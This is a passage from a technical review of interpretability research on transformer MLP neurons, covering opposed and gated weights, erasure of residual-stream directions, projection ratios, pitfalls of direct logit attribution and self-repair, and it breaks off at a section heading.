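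To tell whether a neuron's deletion is conditional, one has to compare its gate weights with its output weights as well as its input weights, because perpendicular gate and input weights can still respond to the same direction. For perpendicular unit vectors u and r, the vectors (u + r)/√2 and (u − r)/√2 are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with u. If they are one neuron's gate and input weights, u alone activates both, and the amount removed again grows with the square of u's strength. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that check for one concept in two such ways. They call this double checking and suggest that it makes detection more precise because fewer inputs satisfy both checks.

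### What a closed gate lets through

A neuron with a closed gate writes nothing if it uses ReLU, as assumed so far, but it can still write if it uses Swish or GELU, which fall to −0.28 and −0.17 respectively for moderately negative inputs.

A negative activation does not make an ordinary neuron reinforce the direction it normally deletes. For example, if a GELU neuron has input weights u and output weights −0.8u, and the stream contains −0.75u, the activation is −0.17. The neuron then writes +0.14u, which moves the stream slightly towards zero. A gated neuron can reinforce the direction when its gate activation is negative, because the input reading it multiplies by the gate keeps its own sign. If the gate of the conditional neuron above is at Swish's lowest point and the stream contains 2u, the neuron writes −0.28 × 2 × (−0.5u) = +0.28u. This increases the stream's component to 2.28u, whereas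 the neuron would reduce it if the gate were open.

Conversely, a neuron with output weights +0.5u reinforces u when its gate is open, but removes up to 14% of it when its gate is closed. Each such neuron removes little, but there are very many of them. Across the middle layers of ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token, and that 53% to 91% of neurons had output weights that pointed at least slightly along their input weights. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two properties tend to go together in OLMo-7B, where the better a neuron's output weights align with its input weights, the less often its gate is positive.

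Dam and Gopalakrishnan split each MLP layer's response to the previous layer's output into the shares contributed by different groups of neurons. In all ten models, aligned neurons with closed gates supplied between 71% and 140% of the cancelling. The share can exceed 100% because aligned neurons with open gates push the other way. Deletion in these real models is spread over several neurons, whose weights make them look like the opposite of deleters.

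In the models without gates (GPT-2, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160m), the cancelling instead came from active neurons with opposed input and output weights, as in the first example of this section. Searching for opposed weights is therefore a reasonable way to find cancelling in these older models, but it would miss most of the cancelling in gated models.

To test whether the negative values cause the cancelling, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually scaling the negative side of Swish down to zero. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from −0.184 to +0.021. In a control with the same training data and Swish unchanged, it ended at −0.170. Three runs agreed closely, and a single run with Llama-3.2-1B gave the same result. This is much stronger evidence than the weights alone provide, though both models are small.

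On average across directions, a gated MLP layer in these models removed 15% to 46% of a direction it read, although it amplified a fifth to a third of directions. A direction that lost 15% at each of ten layers would shrink to a fifth of its size unless something renewed it. Old information could therefore fade without neurons that specialize in clearing it, which would leave less for such neurons to do. It is unclear whether this fading helps the model. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained small models from scratch without the negative side, and these predicted text about as well as ordinary ones. But the models had only 51 million parameters, and neither kind developed cancelling between neighbouring layers.

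Trained models do depend on the negative values for other things. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied the number that enters the activation function, which in a gated neuron is the gate reading. They selected the neurons whose readings over a body of text were distributed least like a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different readings for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues then set only these neurons' negative readings to zero.

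Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. At 1%, the models also became clearly worse at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. As a control, Kong and colleagues treated enough other neurons to cause the same rise in perplexity. This took 20% to 50% of each layer and left grammar largely intact. The damage was greatest in the early layers.

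One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which has no gates, shows how negative readings can carry information. It separated similar inputs, such as those at "for" and "the", mostly by giving both negative readings of different sizes. GELU turns a reading of −0.75 into −0.17 but a reading of −3 into almost exactly 0, so the neuron writes something in the first case and almost nothing in the second.

Kong and colleagues did not examine what these neurons write, so their results do not show that the grammatical damage came from the neurons no longer deleting directions. Their results also do not show that a model needs negative values to learn grammar, because they changed finished models that had no chance to adapt. Qwen2.5-0.5B was able to adapt during training and remained a working language model without negative values, but its loss was 2.89 when training stopped, compared with 2.72 for the control.

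## Neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights

Opposed input and output weights are the easiest sign of deletion to look for, because computing the cosine similarity of w_in and w_out doesn't require any text or running the model. Gerstner and Schütze computed it in less than a minute per model, while collecting the strongest activations of every neuron in one model, over 20 million tokens, took them about 25 hours. However, opposed weights do not prove that a neuron deletes anything, and a layer can delete a direction without them.

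### What chance would produce

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√768, or 0.036. A cosine similarity of −0.5 is therefore about 14 standard deviations from zero. If the weights were random, the most extreme of the model's 36,864 neurons would probably reach only about ±0.15. In OLMo-7B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, −0.5 is 32 standard deviations from zero.

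This rules out chance as the explanation for a single neuron's negative cosine, but not a pattern shared by the whole layer. If all the input weights in a layer leaned towards a common direction and all the output weights leaned away from it, every neuron would have a negative cosine. So would mismatched pairs, which combine the input weights of one neuron with the output weights of another. Mismatched pairs from the same layer are therefore a better baseline.

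In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) tested whole layers this way. They kept each model's input and output weights but re-paired them at random 999 times. For each version, they computed how symmetric the layer's Jacobian is. This score rises when neurons write along or against directions that they or their neighbours read. Every trained model scored higher than all of its re-paired versions, while untrained models scored within the range of theirs. So training matches each neuron's output weights to its own input weights.

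The cosine should also use the direction that the neuron reads in the residual stream itself, which is w_in multiplied by the normalization constants γ. For example, w_in = (1, 1) and w_out = (−1, 1) are perpendicular. But if γ = (1, 0.1), the neuron reads the direction (1, 0.1), whose cosine similarity with w_out is −0.63.

### Models without gates

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues argued that some neurons are better understood as carrying out an action than as representing a feature, and compared them to motor neurons. They also computed the cosines between neurons' input and output weights. According to Gerstner and Schütze's summary, the values for GPT-2 were roughly between −0.8 and 0.8, and the strongly negative ones were mostly in the earlier layers.

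If a neuron's output weights have length 1 and a cosine similarity of −0.8 with its input weights, the part opposing the input weights has length 0.8 and the perpendicular part has length 0.6. Even the most opposed neurons in GPT-2 therefore write substantially in other directions, as well as cancelling what they read.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and Pythia, most of the neurons that were active on very many tokens had nearly opposite input and output weights, but they did not explain why. This pattern fits managing the residual stream better than detecting features, since a neuron that is active almost everywhere hardly distinguishes one text from another. If such a neuron used ReLU, it would also be almost linear and would remove a fixed share of the direction it reads, apart from the effect of normalization and a constant. That would suit a neuron that controls scale, but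 the cosine similarity between its input and output weights is not enough to show that it does.

Milder opposition is common in these models. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report median cosines between input and output weights of −0.096 for GPT-2, −0.102 for GPT-2 medium and −0.362 for Pythia-160m. Pythia-160m's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so its median cosine is about 10 standard deviations below the mean of 0 expected for random vectors.

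Oh and colleagues tracked how the pattern formed in models they trained. In the largest, an ungated model with 405 million parameters, the share of neurons that write against the direction they read rose from half before training to 83% after. They measured the direction each neuron reads on actual text, accounting for normalization and the slope of the activation function. This made little difference in their ungated models, where the weights alone gave the same sign for 96% to 99% of neurons.

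The depth profile matches GPT-2's. In models of four to twelve layers, almost all neurons near the input had opposed weights, except in the first layer of the twelve-layer model. In the back half, between a quarter and a half of neurons had aligned weights. The strength of the opposition was also very uneven. Measured by the squared dot product of each neuron's input and output weights, 133 to 471 of a layer's 4,096 neurons accounted for half of the layer's total.

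The opposition between input and output weights depends on something in the order of the training tokens. Oh and colleagues tested a version of the idea that it is merely a side effect of gradient descent by training on web text with the tokens in random order, which preserves how often each token occurs but destroys the context. The strongest neurons then showed almost no opposition overall, whereas training on ordinary web text, stories, news and books produced it every time. They could not say which property of ordered text is responsible.

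Oh and colleagues also shuffled the output weights among a layer's neurons partway through training. Each neuron's output weights then moved back towards those its input weights had been paired with in an undisturbed run, while the input weights hardly changed. When the input weights were shuffled instead, the output weights were again the ones that adapted. In three of the four runs with shuffled output weights, however, the loss recovered completely while the output weights were still only about half aligned with the originals, so a model can evidently do equally well with a rather different set of pairs.

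The function of these neurons is less clear. In about seven of ten cases, a neuron wrote against the direction it read, neurons in later layers responded to what it wrote, and the next-token scores barely changed. Only one neuron in twelve changed the scores appreciably. This is compatible with clearing space, but a later neuron that reads u will respond whenever an earlier one removes u, whether the removal was meant to clear space or was part of a computation. Reversing the output weights of the opposed neurons shifted the model's predictions towards common tokens, so the sign of those weights matters. Oh and colleagues do not establish why training produces opposed weights.

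### Six classes of gated neurons

A gated neuron reads the residual stream through two vectors, w_in and w_gate, so its output vector, w_out, can relate to its input weights in more ways. Gerstner and Schütze divided neurons into six classes by the cosines of w_out with w_in and with w_gate. They ignored the sign of the cosine with w_gate because it carries no information on its own.

In the table, "aligned" means a cosine above 0.5, "opposed" means one below −0.5, and "unrelated" means anything in between. The shares come from their counts for the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B.

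| Class | w_in and w_out | w_gate and w_out | What the neuron does when its gate is open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | aligned | aligned or opposed | strengthens a direction that both vectors read | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | aligned | unrelated | strengthens what w_in reads | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposed | aligned or opposed | weakens a direction that both vectors read | 0.2% |
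| Conditional depletion | opposed | unrelated | weakens what w_in reads | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned or opposed | adds or subtracts the gate's direction, by an amount that depends on w_in | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes a direction that neither vector reads | 54.6% |

Both kinds of depletion neurons together make up under 4% of OLMo-7B's neurons, and both kinds of enrichment neurons are about nine times as common. Gerstner and Schütze examined twelve models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and they describe Llama-3.2-3B in most detail. About 25% of its neurons write along a direction they read, and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Enrichment, both kinds of depletion and proportional change together account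 for less than 5% of the model's neurons.

The distribution over layers was similar in all twelve models, except in the first layer, which differed a good deal from model to model. The median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early and middle layers and turned negative towards the end. In the last three layers of Llama-3.2-3B, a separate cluster of neurons appeared near the depletion corner. OLMo also had a cluster of conditional depletion neurons in its middle layers.

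The threshold of 0.5 affects these shares considerably. A neuron in OLMo-7B with a cosine of −0.4 counts as unrelated, even though it is more than 25 standard deviations from chance. Gerstner and Schütze noticed that many of their orthogonal output neurons cluster around a positive cosine between w_in and w_out rather than around zero, so these neurons write partly along the direction they read. Hardly any neuron has a cosine close to ±1, so the typical enrichment neuron adds something related to its input rather than an exact copy, as when a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

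Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons supply such associations for recalling facts, and that late depletion neurons remove attributes that the next token does not need. Removing attributes is close to memory management, but some of these neurons appear to have a different role. Gerstner and Schütze compared their classes in OLMo-7B with the effect of each neuron's output weights on the vocabulary. Of the 243 depletion neurons whose three vectors all lie roughly along one line, about half had output weights that singled out particular tokens, so those neurons probably adjust predictions.

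Fewer than 1% of the 12,439 conditional depletion neurons had output weights of that kind. Conditional depletion neurons are better candidates for clearing internal directions, partly because they are much more numerous. But many of them are well before the last layer, where vocabulary projection may show nothing even for a neuron that eventually affects particular tokens.

### Why gated and ungated models look different

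Opposed weights are common in the early layers of GPT-2 but in the late layers of gated models. Gerstner and Schütze take this as evidence that the two kinds of model have quite different internal structures. The neurons' behavior differs less than their weights suggest, because the same cosine can have opposite effects in the two designs.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan derived how much each neuron stretches or shrinks what it reads, on average over directions. A positive value means stretching and a negative one shrinking. Leaving out the factors for normalization, the effect is:

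without a gate: f′(w_in · x) × (w_in · w_out)

with a gate: f(w_gate · x) × (w_in · w_out) + f′(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × (w_gate · w_out)

Here f′ is the slope of the activation function. Without a gate, the neuron's effect on what it reads has the same sign as w_in · w_out whenever the slope is positive. GELU's slope is almost never negative. It drops below zero only for readings under −0.75 and never goes below −0.13, so opposed weights nearly always mean that the neuron shrinks what it reads.

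For a conditional neuron with a gate, w_gate · w_out is small, so the first term matters most. That term contains the value of f, so its sign flips when the gate closes. Most gates are closed at any given token, so the many enrichment neurons in the early and middle layers of gated models act much like the opposed neurons in GPT-2's early layers.

Across the middle layers of ten gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that opposed neurons with open gates removed between 1.5% and 11.5% of the previous layer's output. They counted every neuron with a negative dot product as opposed, not just those below −0.5. The share removed was highest in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. In OLMo-1B, opposed neurons with open gates were the main source of shrinking early in training, and aligned neurons with closed gates were the main source later.

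It is less certain that the late layers of gated models delete much. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of OLMo-1B's neurons on real text and found that the strongest neurons in the last layer reinforced what they read, and that the layer as a whole stretched its input more than it shrank it. By contrast, the weights alone would suggest depletion, since OLMo-1B is one of the twelve models whose median cosine is negative at the end.

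Closed gates could explain this mismatch, but Gerstner and Schütze found that lower cosines are linked to open gates in OLMo-7B, which would favour real depletion. Settling the matter would require measuring both the gates and the weights in the last layers.

In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze only planned ablation experiments. A follow-up paper, *Weakening neurons* (Gerstner, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2026), uses the names strengthening and weakening instead of enrichment and depletion. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, it found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. This suggests that these neurons matter more than their small number would imply. But with a negative gate value, a conditional depletion neuron reinforces the direction it reads, so the finding is not evidence that deletion makes these neurons important.

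### One neuron, four sign combinations

The "again" neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows how much a depletion neuron's behaviour can vary. Gerstner and Schütze label it 31.9634, for neuron 9,634 of layer 31, counting from zero. The cosine between its w_in and w_out is −0.85, so it is among the most clearly opposed neurons.

The 2025 paper and GLUScope, the same researchers' 2026 tool for inspecting gated neurons, use opposite signs for this neuron's w_in and w_out. In the paper, w_in points to "again" and w_out to "minus again", the direction away from "again". GLUScope swaps these two directions. The gate weights point to "minus again" in both the paper and the tool. This difference doesn't change what the neuron adds to the stream, but it reverses the sign of the activation. The neuron's strongest activation, just before the word "Meanwhile", is therefore 5.12 in the paper and −5.12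 in GLUScope.

With GLUScope's signs, the neuron has these four ways to act:

| Gate reading | Input reading | What w_in finds in the stream | What the neuron adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | "minus again" | "again" | cancels |
| positive | negative | "again" | "minus again" | cancels |
| negative | positive | "minus again" | a little "minus again" | reinforces |
| negative | negative | "again" | a little "again" | reinforces |

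The neuron removes "again" when its gate is positive and its input is negative, which is the most common combination (67.7% of activations). Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this stops the model from predicting "again" where a similar adverb such as "meanwhile" belongs, which would mean the neuron is revising a prediction.

When both readings are positive, the neuron removes "minus again", with activations of up to 3.48. The texts where this happens have no obvious connection to "again". The strongest examples include "door" before "often" and the end of "volcanoes" before "body". Gerstner and Schütze guess that superposition sometimes makes the stream point away from "again" by accident, and that the neuron removes this interference.

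When both readings are negative (17.3% of cases), the neuron reinforces "again". These activations reach only 1.58, although the texts that produce them fit "again" best. The two combinations with a positive input reading make up the remaining 15%, and Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in the texts for either.

So this neuron cancels what it reads at least two thirds of the time and reinforces it at least a sixth of the time. None of the four cases looks like clearing out old information, which would serve little purpose in the last layer because there are no later layers to use the space.

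The frequencies also show a weakness of comparing weight vectors. The gate and input weights have a cosine similarity of 0.72, so their readings would share a sign about 75% of the time if the stream pointed in all directions equally often. They actually share a sign at most 32% of the time, so the stream must strongly favour some directions.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan faced the same problem when they compared the outputs of neighbouring layers, because a few dimensions that are large at every token can dominate a cosine. They removed the five largest dimensions and subtracted each layer's average output before comparing. A cosine between weights has no such correction, so directions that rarely occur in the residual stream affect it as much as directions that are always present.

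### Hand-picked neurons and accidental weights

The "again" neuron is one of six that Gerstner and Schütze examined closely, one per class. They searched only among neurons whose output weights strongly promote or suppress a specific set of tokens, and mostly chose the most extreme example in each class. All six neurons are in the last few layers. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they could be accused of cherry-picking, and that their readings may not apply to earlier or less interpretable neurons. This limitation matters a great deal for memory management, because it should be most useful in the middle layers and none of the six neurons are there.

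Even in this selection, the label "depletion" can mislead. Both reading vectors of the conditional depletion neuron respond to the absence of "these" from the stream and the presence of words like "today" or "nowadays". The neuron then promotes "these", presumably because "these days" would fit. It adds a new prediction in practice, although geometrically it depletes "minus these".

Opposed weights can also result from the way a model stores its features. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained in 2022, two features that rarely occurred together were often stored in opposite directions. A neuron that reads one of these features and writes the other would have input and output weights with a cosine of −1. It would cancel what it reads, but only because writing the new feature and erasing the old one are the same operation. A search for opposed weights cannot distinguish this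 neuron from one that exists to free space.

Large weights may also serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes how superposition makes it hard to read a network's weights like a computer program. When directions overlap, two parts of a model can have a strong connection, called an interference weight, that remains after training because it does little harm. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, accidental overlap is unlikely to produce a cosine of −0.5 between a single neuron's input and output weights. It could more easily explain the many neurons with slightly negative cosines. It also makes it hard to tell from the weights which of an opposed neuron's connections to later neurons serve a purpose.

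Oh and colleagues tracked how a model's loss depends, during training, on the part of each neuron's output weights that lies along its input weights, which indicates whether the model uses the opposition. The matching of input and output weights was detectable within the first hundred steps, but the loss came to depend on that part only between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Their models therefore use the opposition by the end of training, although it may have been incidental for the first thousand steps.

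## Erasure measured while a model runs

A neuron's weights determine what it reads and writes, but whether it removes anything depends on what is in the residual stream when it acts. To measure removal, researchers run the model on text, follow one component's output from layer to layer and check how much of it is left. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) reports this measurement for GELU-4L, a small model, and gives a concrete example of the memory management that Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2021.

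Erasure here means that a component writes its output to the residual stream, later components use that output, and then an erasing component reads it and writes its negative.

### The projection ratio

Their measure is the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the output of the component under study at one token, and ‖b‖ is its length. If a is the stream at some later point, the ratio a·b/‖b‖² is the share of b still present. For example, if a head wrote b = (2, 0) and the stream is later (1, 5), the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5, so half of b remains. The 5 makes no difference because it lies in a direction perpendicular to b. If a is instead the output of another component, the ratio measures how much of b that component added or removed. A component that wrote (−1, 3) would have a ratio of −0.5, meaning it removed half of b.

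Unlike cosine similarity, the projection ratio measures how much of an output is gone. However, it may fall because a component wrote against b for an unrelated reason. A ratio of 0 also does not prove that the information is lost, since an earlier component may have copied it to another direction.

### A head whose output disappears

GELU-4L is built like GPT-2, with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Janiak and colleagues ran it on 300 random passages from this data and computed projection ratios for every attention head and MLP layer. The most striking case was head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2).

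The projection ratio was about 1 after L0H2 wrote its output, and it stayed there through the end of layer 1. After the layer 2 attention heads, the median fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote against L0H2's output, together removing a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the values ran from 70% to 113%, so for at least a quarter of the tokens, the six heads removed more than L0H2 had written.

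An attention head uses the residual stream both to decide which tokens to attend to and to get the content it copies from them. To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the content only, so the heads attended to the same tokens as before. After the layer 2 heads, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained, compared with 0.12 in the normal run, and the projection ratios of the individual erasing heads went close to zero. Most of the removal therefore depends on reading L0H2's output. In the altered run, the fraction remaining fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components erase some of it too.

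This experiment is much better evidence of erasure than opposed weights, because it shows how much disappears and why. But the erasers are attention heads, so it does not show that any neuron erases information. Janiak and colleagues also did not identify which components use L0H2's output before it is erased, or show that anything else uses the space afterwards. They caution that they studied one head in one model, and they picked that head because its results stood out.

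### Why erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is a common way to estimate how much a component contributed to a prediction. It credits the component with the score that its output would give if it went straight through the unembedding. For a comparison between two tokens A and B, the credit is:

credit = o · (u_A − u_B)

Here o is the component's output, scaled by the final normalization, and u_A and u_B are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. One can compute this direct effect for any component, including a neuron.

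Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Suppose that an early head's output would raise the logit of "bottom" relative to "top" by 2, and later heads remove 90% of that output. The method credits the early head with +2 and the later heads with −1.8. A researcher might conclude that the early head promotes "bottom" and the later ones suppress it, although together they contribute only 0.2. The sum over all components is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

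In GELU-4L, Janiak and colleagues compared the credit of L0H2 with that of the erasing heads, using the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 passages. They counted only the part of the erasing heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The correlation was −0.702 and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. This is less than the 90.7% measured in the stream, perhaps because the heads also write in other directions, which the projection ratio ignores but which may affect the token scores.

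They then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt for each in which that token was the model's top prediction:

| Text so far | Top prediction | Runner-up | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| a Python class, up to the word "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
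| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

Direct logit attribution gave L0H2 significant credit in all four prompts. Janiak and colleagues then replaced L0H2's input with activations from 300 unrelated passages of the same length. Its credit hardly changed, so L0H2 got credit for "bottom" even when its input had nothing to do with cupboards. The same replacement greatly changed the credit of four other heads, chosen for having the highest credit on these prompts.

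The credit given to L0H2 is spurious because layer 2 removes most of the head's output before it reaches the unembedding. This result alone doesn't establish that, since it would also fit a head that was correctly credited because it raised "bottom" by a fixed amount in every text. Janiak and colleagues searched for tokens that would produce spurious credit, so the four prompts show that it can happen but not how often.

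### Information or a constant

The same result makes it less clear what the six heads erase. If L0H2's credit barely depends on the text, much of its output may be a constant, which carries no information. Janiak and colleagues did not test this inference.

The projection ratio cannot distinguish removing information from removing a constant part of the output. Suppose a head writes (3, 1) at some tokens and (3, −1) at others. Only the second entry varies, so only it carries information. If later heads wrote (−3, 0) at every token, the projection ratio of their output would be −0.9. They would appear to erase 90% of the first head's output while leaving all of its information in place.

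The causal test doesn't rule out a constant, because heads that read a constant and write its negative would also stop when they could no longer read it. A constant would also be easier to erase. An attention head has to attend to the current token to erase something specific to it, but if L0H2 wrote the same vector at every token, a head in layer 2 could read it from any token and cancel it at the current one.

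One could test this by subtracting from L0H2's output its mean over many tokens, doing the same for the erasing heads, and recomputing the projection ratio. In the example, the ratio would go from −0.9 to 0. If the heads reversed everything L0H2 wrote, it would stay near −0.9.

The mean should also be computed separately for each position in the text. The replacement passages were as long as the prompts, so L0H2 received different words at the same position. Its output could therefore encode how far into the text a token is. That would be real information, and it could well be useful to early layers but not to later ones. If the erasure remained after subtracting the overall mean but disappeared after subtracting the mean at each position, the erased information would be position.

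Patrawala and colleagues have already run a similar test on whole layers in larger models. They found that neighbouring layers' outputs tend to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. They also compared each layer's output with the next layer's output at a different token. If the next layer mainly cancelled a constant, these outputs should oppose each other too. In layers 4 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, their average similarity was −0.004, so a constant explains almost none of the opposition. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's comparison, which left out each layer's average output, supports the same conclusion.

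### Which layers oppose each other, and when

In the models that Patrawala and colleagues studied, MLP layers oppose earlier outputs more than attention heads do. An MLP layer's output tended to oppose both the attention output just before it and the previous MLP layer's output. Attention outputs opposed earlier MLP outputs but pointed in similar directions to one another. If erasure happens in these models, neurons probably do much of it, unlike in GELU-4L.

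The timing makes it less likely that the purpose is to free space. Patrawala and colleagues point out that a model could clear a direction at any later layer, after several layers had used it. But the opposition comes almost entirely from the next layer, which leaves only one layer to use the information. L0H2's output fits memory management better, since it stays in the stream for all of layer 1 before the heads of layer 2 remove it.

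The opposition also varies with the token. Patrawala and colleagues counted the pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B whose outputs had a cosine similarity below −0.1. They found an average of 12.4 such pairs at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally had some of the highest counts. In a separate test, the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. They suggest that layers correct each other more where a token's meaning depends on its context. The opposition would then be part of a computation rather than a way of managing the residual stream.

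The count was zero at the start-of-text marker, where scale control should be easiest. So neighbouring layers do not seem to control the residual stream's length there, though layers further apart might.

Training produces the opposition. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, began to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might explain its absence. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's later work suggests another explanation for GPT-2, its lack of gates.

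### Self-repair

Other evidence about MLP layers comes from removing a component to see what happens. The prediction often suffers less than the component's direct effect would suggest, because later parts of the model change what they contribute. This is called self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as:

self-repair = change in the token's logit − change in the component's direct effect

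If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Erasure produces self-repair, but so does a backup that takes over a missing component's job. Suppose a component adds 1 to the score of the right token:

| What compensates | Its contribution in the normal run | After removal | Total score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eraser | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3, then 0 |
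| A backup | 0 | +0.7 | 1, then 0.7 |

In both cases the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, so the self-repair is 0.7. Telling them apart requires looking at the normal run. The eraser responds by erasing less, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found both responses in *The Hydra Effect*. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured how this changed the direct effects of all later layers on the score of the model's most likely next token.

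Removing an attention layer that promoted this token often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLP layers that had been lowering the token's score also lowered it less. At layer 23, a linear fit between the removed attention layers' direct effects and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers. Attention played a larger part at earlier layers. Together, the two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

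McGrath and colleagues found that some MLP layers react to what attention layers write and partly cancel its effect on the output. They call this "erasure/memory-management", but they measured the score of the top prediction. A layer that lowers this score may be correcting the prediction or preventing overconfidence, neither of which frees space in the residual stream. They also removed entire layers, so they could not tell which neurons were responsible. They note that such MLP layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they respond to the model's own computations.

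### How much of it is normalization

Some self-repair involves no response from any head or neuron. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, because the component's output tends to point partly along it. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which raises everything that is left. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

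S and S′ are the normalization's scaling factors before and after the removal. If a token has a logit of 12, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.24 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets almost half of the loss.

They tested this on one million tokens of The Pile, a large text collection. For a late head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The scale changed in this direction on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zeros. Zero ablation can therefore produce apparent self-repair even in a model where nothing downstream reacts.

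Across many layers and models, normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda summarize this as possibly 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure is also rough, because they clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without clipping, a few tokens with tiny direct effects gave extreme values that dominated the average. They acknowledge the result could partly mean that normalization more than compensated on 30% of tokens and did little on the rest.

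In a later study, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute a much smaller share to normalization, at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This may be because they changed only one or two neurons at a time, which may alter the stream's length less than replacing a whole head's output does.

### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also looked for the neurons behind the MLP layers' response. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the output of head L10H11, which comes just before the last MLP layer. They selected the 2% of cases in which this MLP layer compensated most, and in each case found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's score in the normal run (a negative direct effect) and lowered it less after the replacement, which is anti-erasure. The MLP layer as a whole almost always raised that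 score, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have missed the erasing neurons.

A few neurons did much of the compensating. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8 in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Compensation was similarly concentrated in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In most of these models, the top neurons typically had negative direct effects in the normal run, but in Llama-7B only the top neuron did.

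The concentration is easy to overstate, because Rushing and Nanda ranked the neurons after seeing how much each one had changed. Among thousands of neurons, some will change in the right direction by chance, and the largest of these changes will be at the top of the ranking. The top neurons' changes could also add up to more than the layer's total change if other neurons changed in the opposite direction. By their estimate, about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely changed, while the other 40% had small changes that mostly cancelled out but were not negligible in combined size. Comparing these results with the effect of removing an unrelated head would show how much concentration to expect by chance.

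The neurons that contribute most to the repair also vary from token to token. Among the tokens where removing L10H11 led to the most repair, no neuron was in the top ten for more than 16%. These neurons seem to depend on the prediction, unlike a neuron that clears one fixed leftover. Rushing and Nanda suggest they may be related to suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular sets of tokens. They may also resemble copy suppression, in which an attention head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers already predict.

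McGrath and colleagues measured compensation by direct effect, using the unembedding, as did Rushing and Nanda. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is why researchers had found compensating components only in late layers, since direct effects become less reliable further from the output. If a neuron in layer 10 clears a direction before layer 15 reads it, the neuron may not directly change any token's score. Self-repair studies would then miss this eraser, which is the kind of neuron the argument from crowding predicts.

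### Opposition that is there all along

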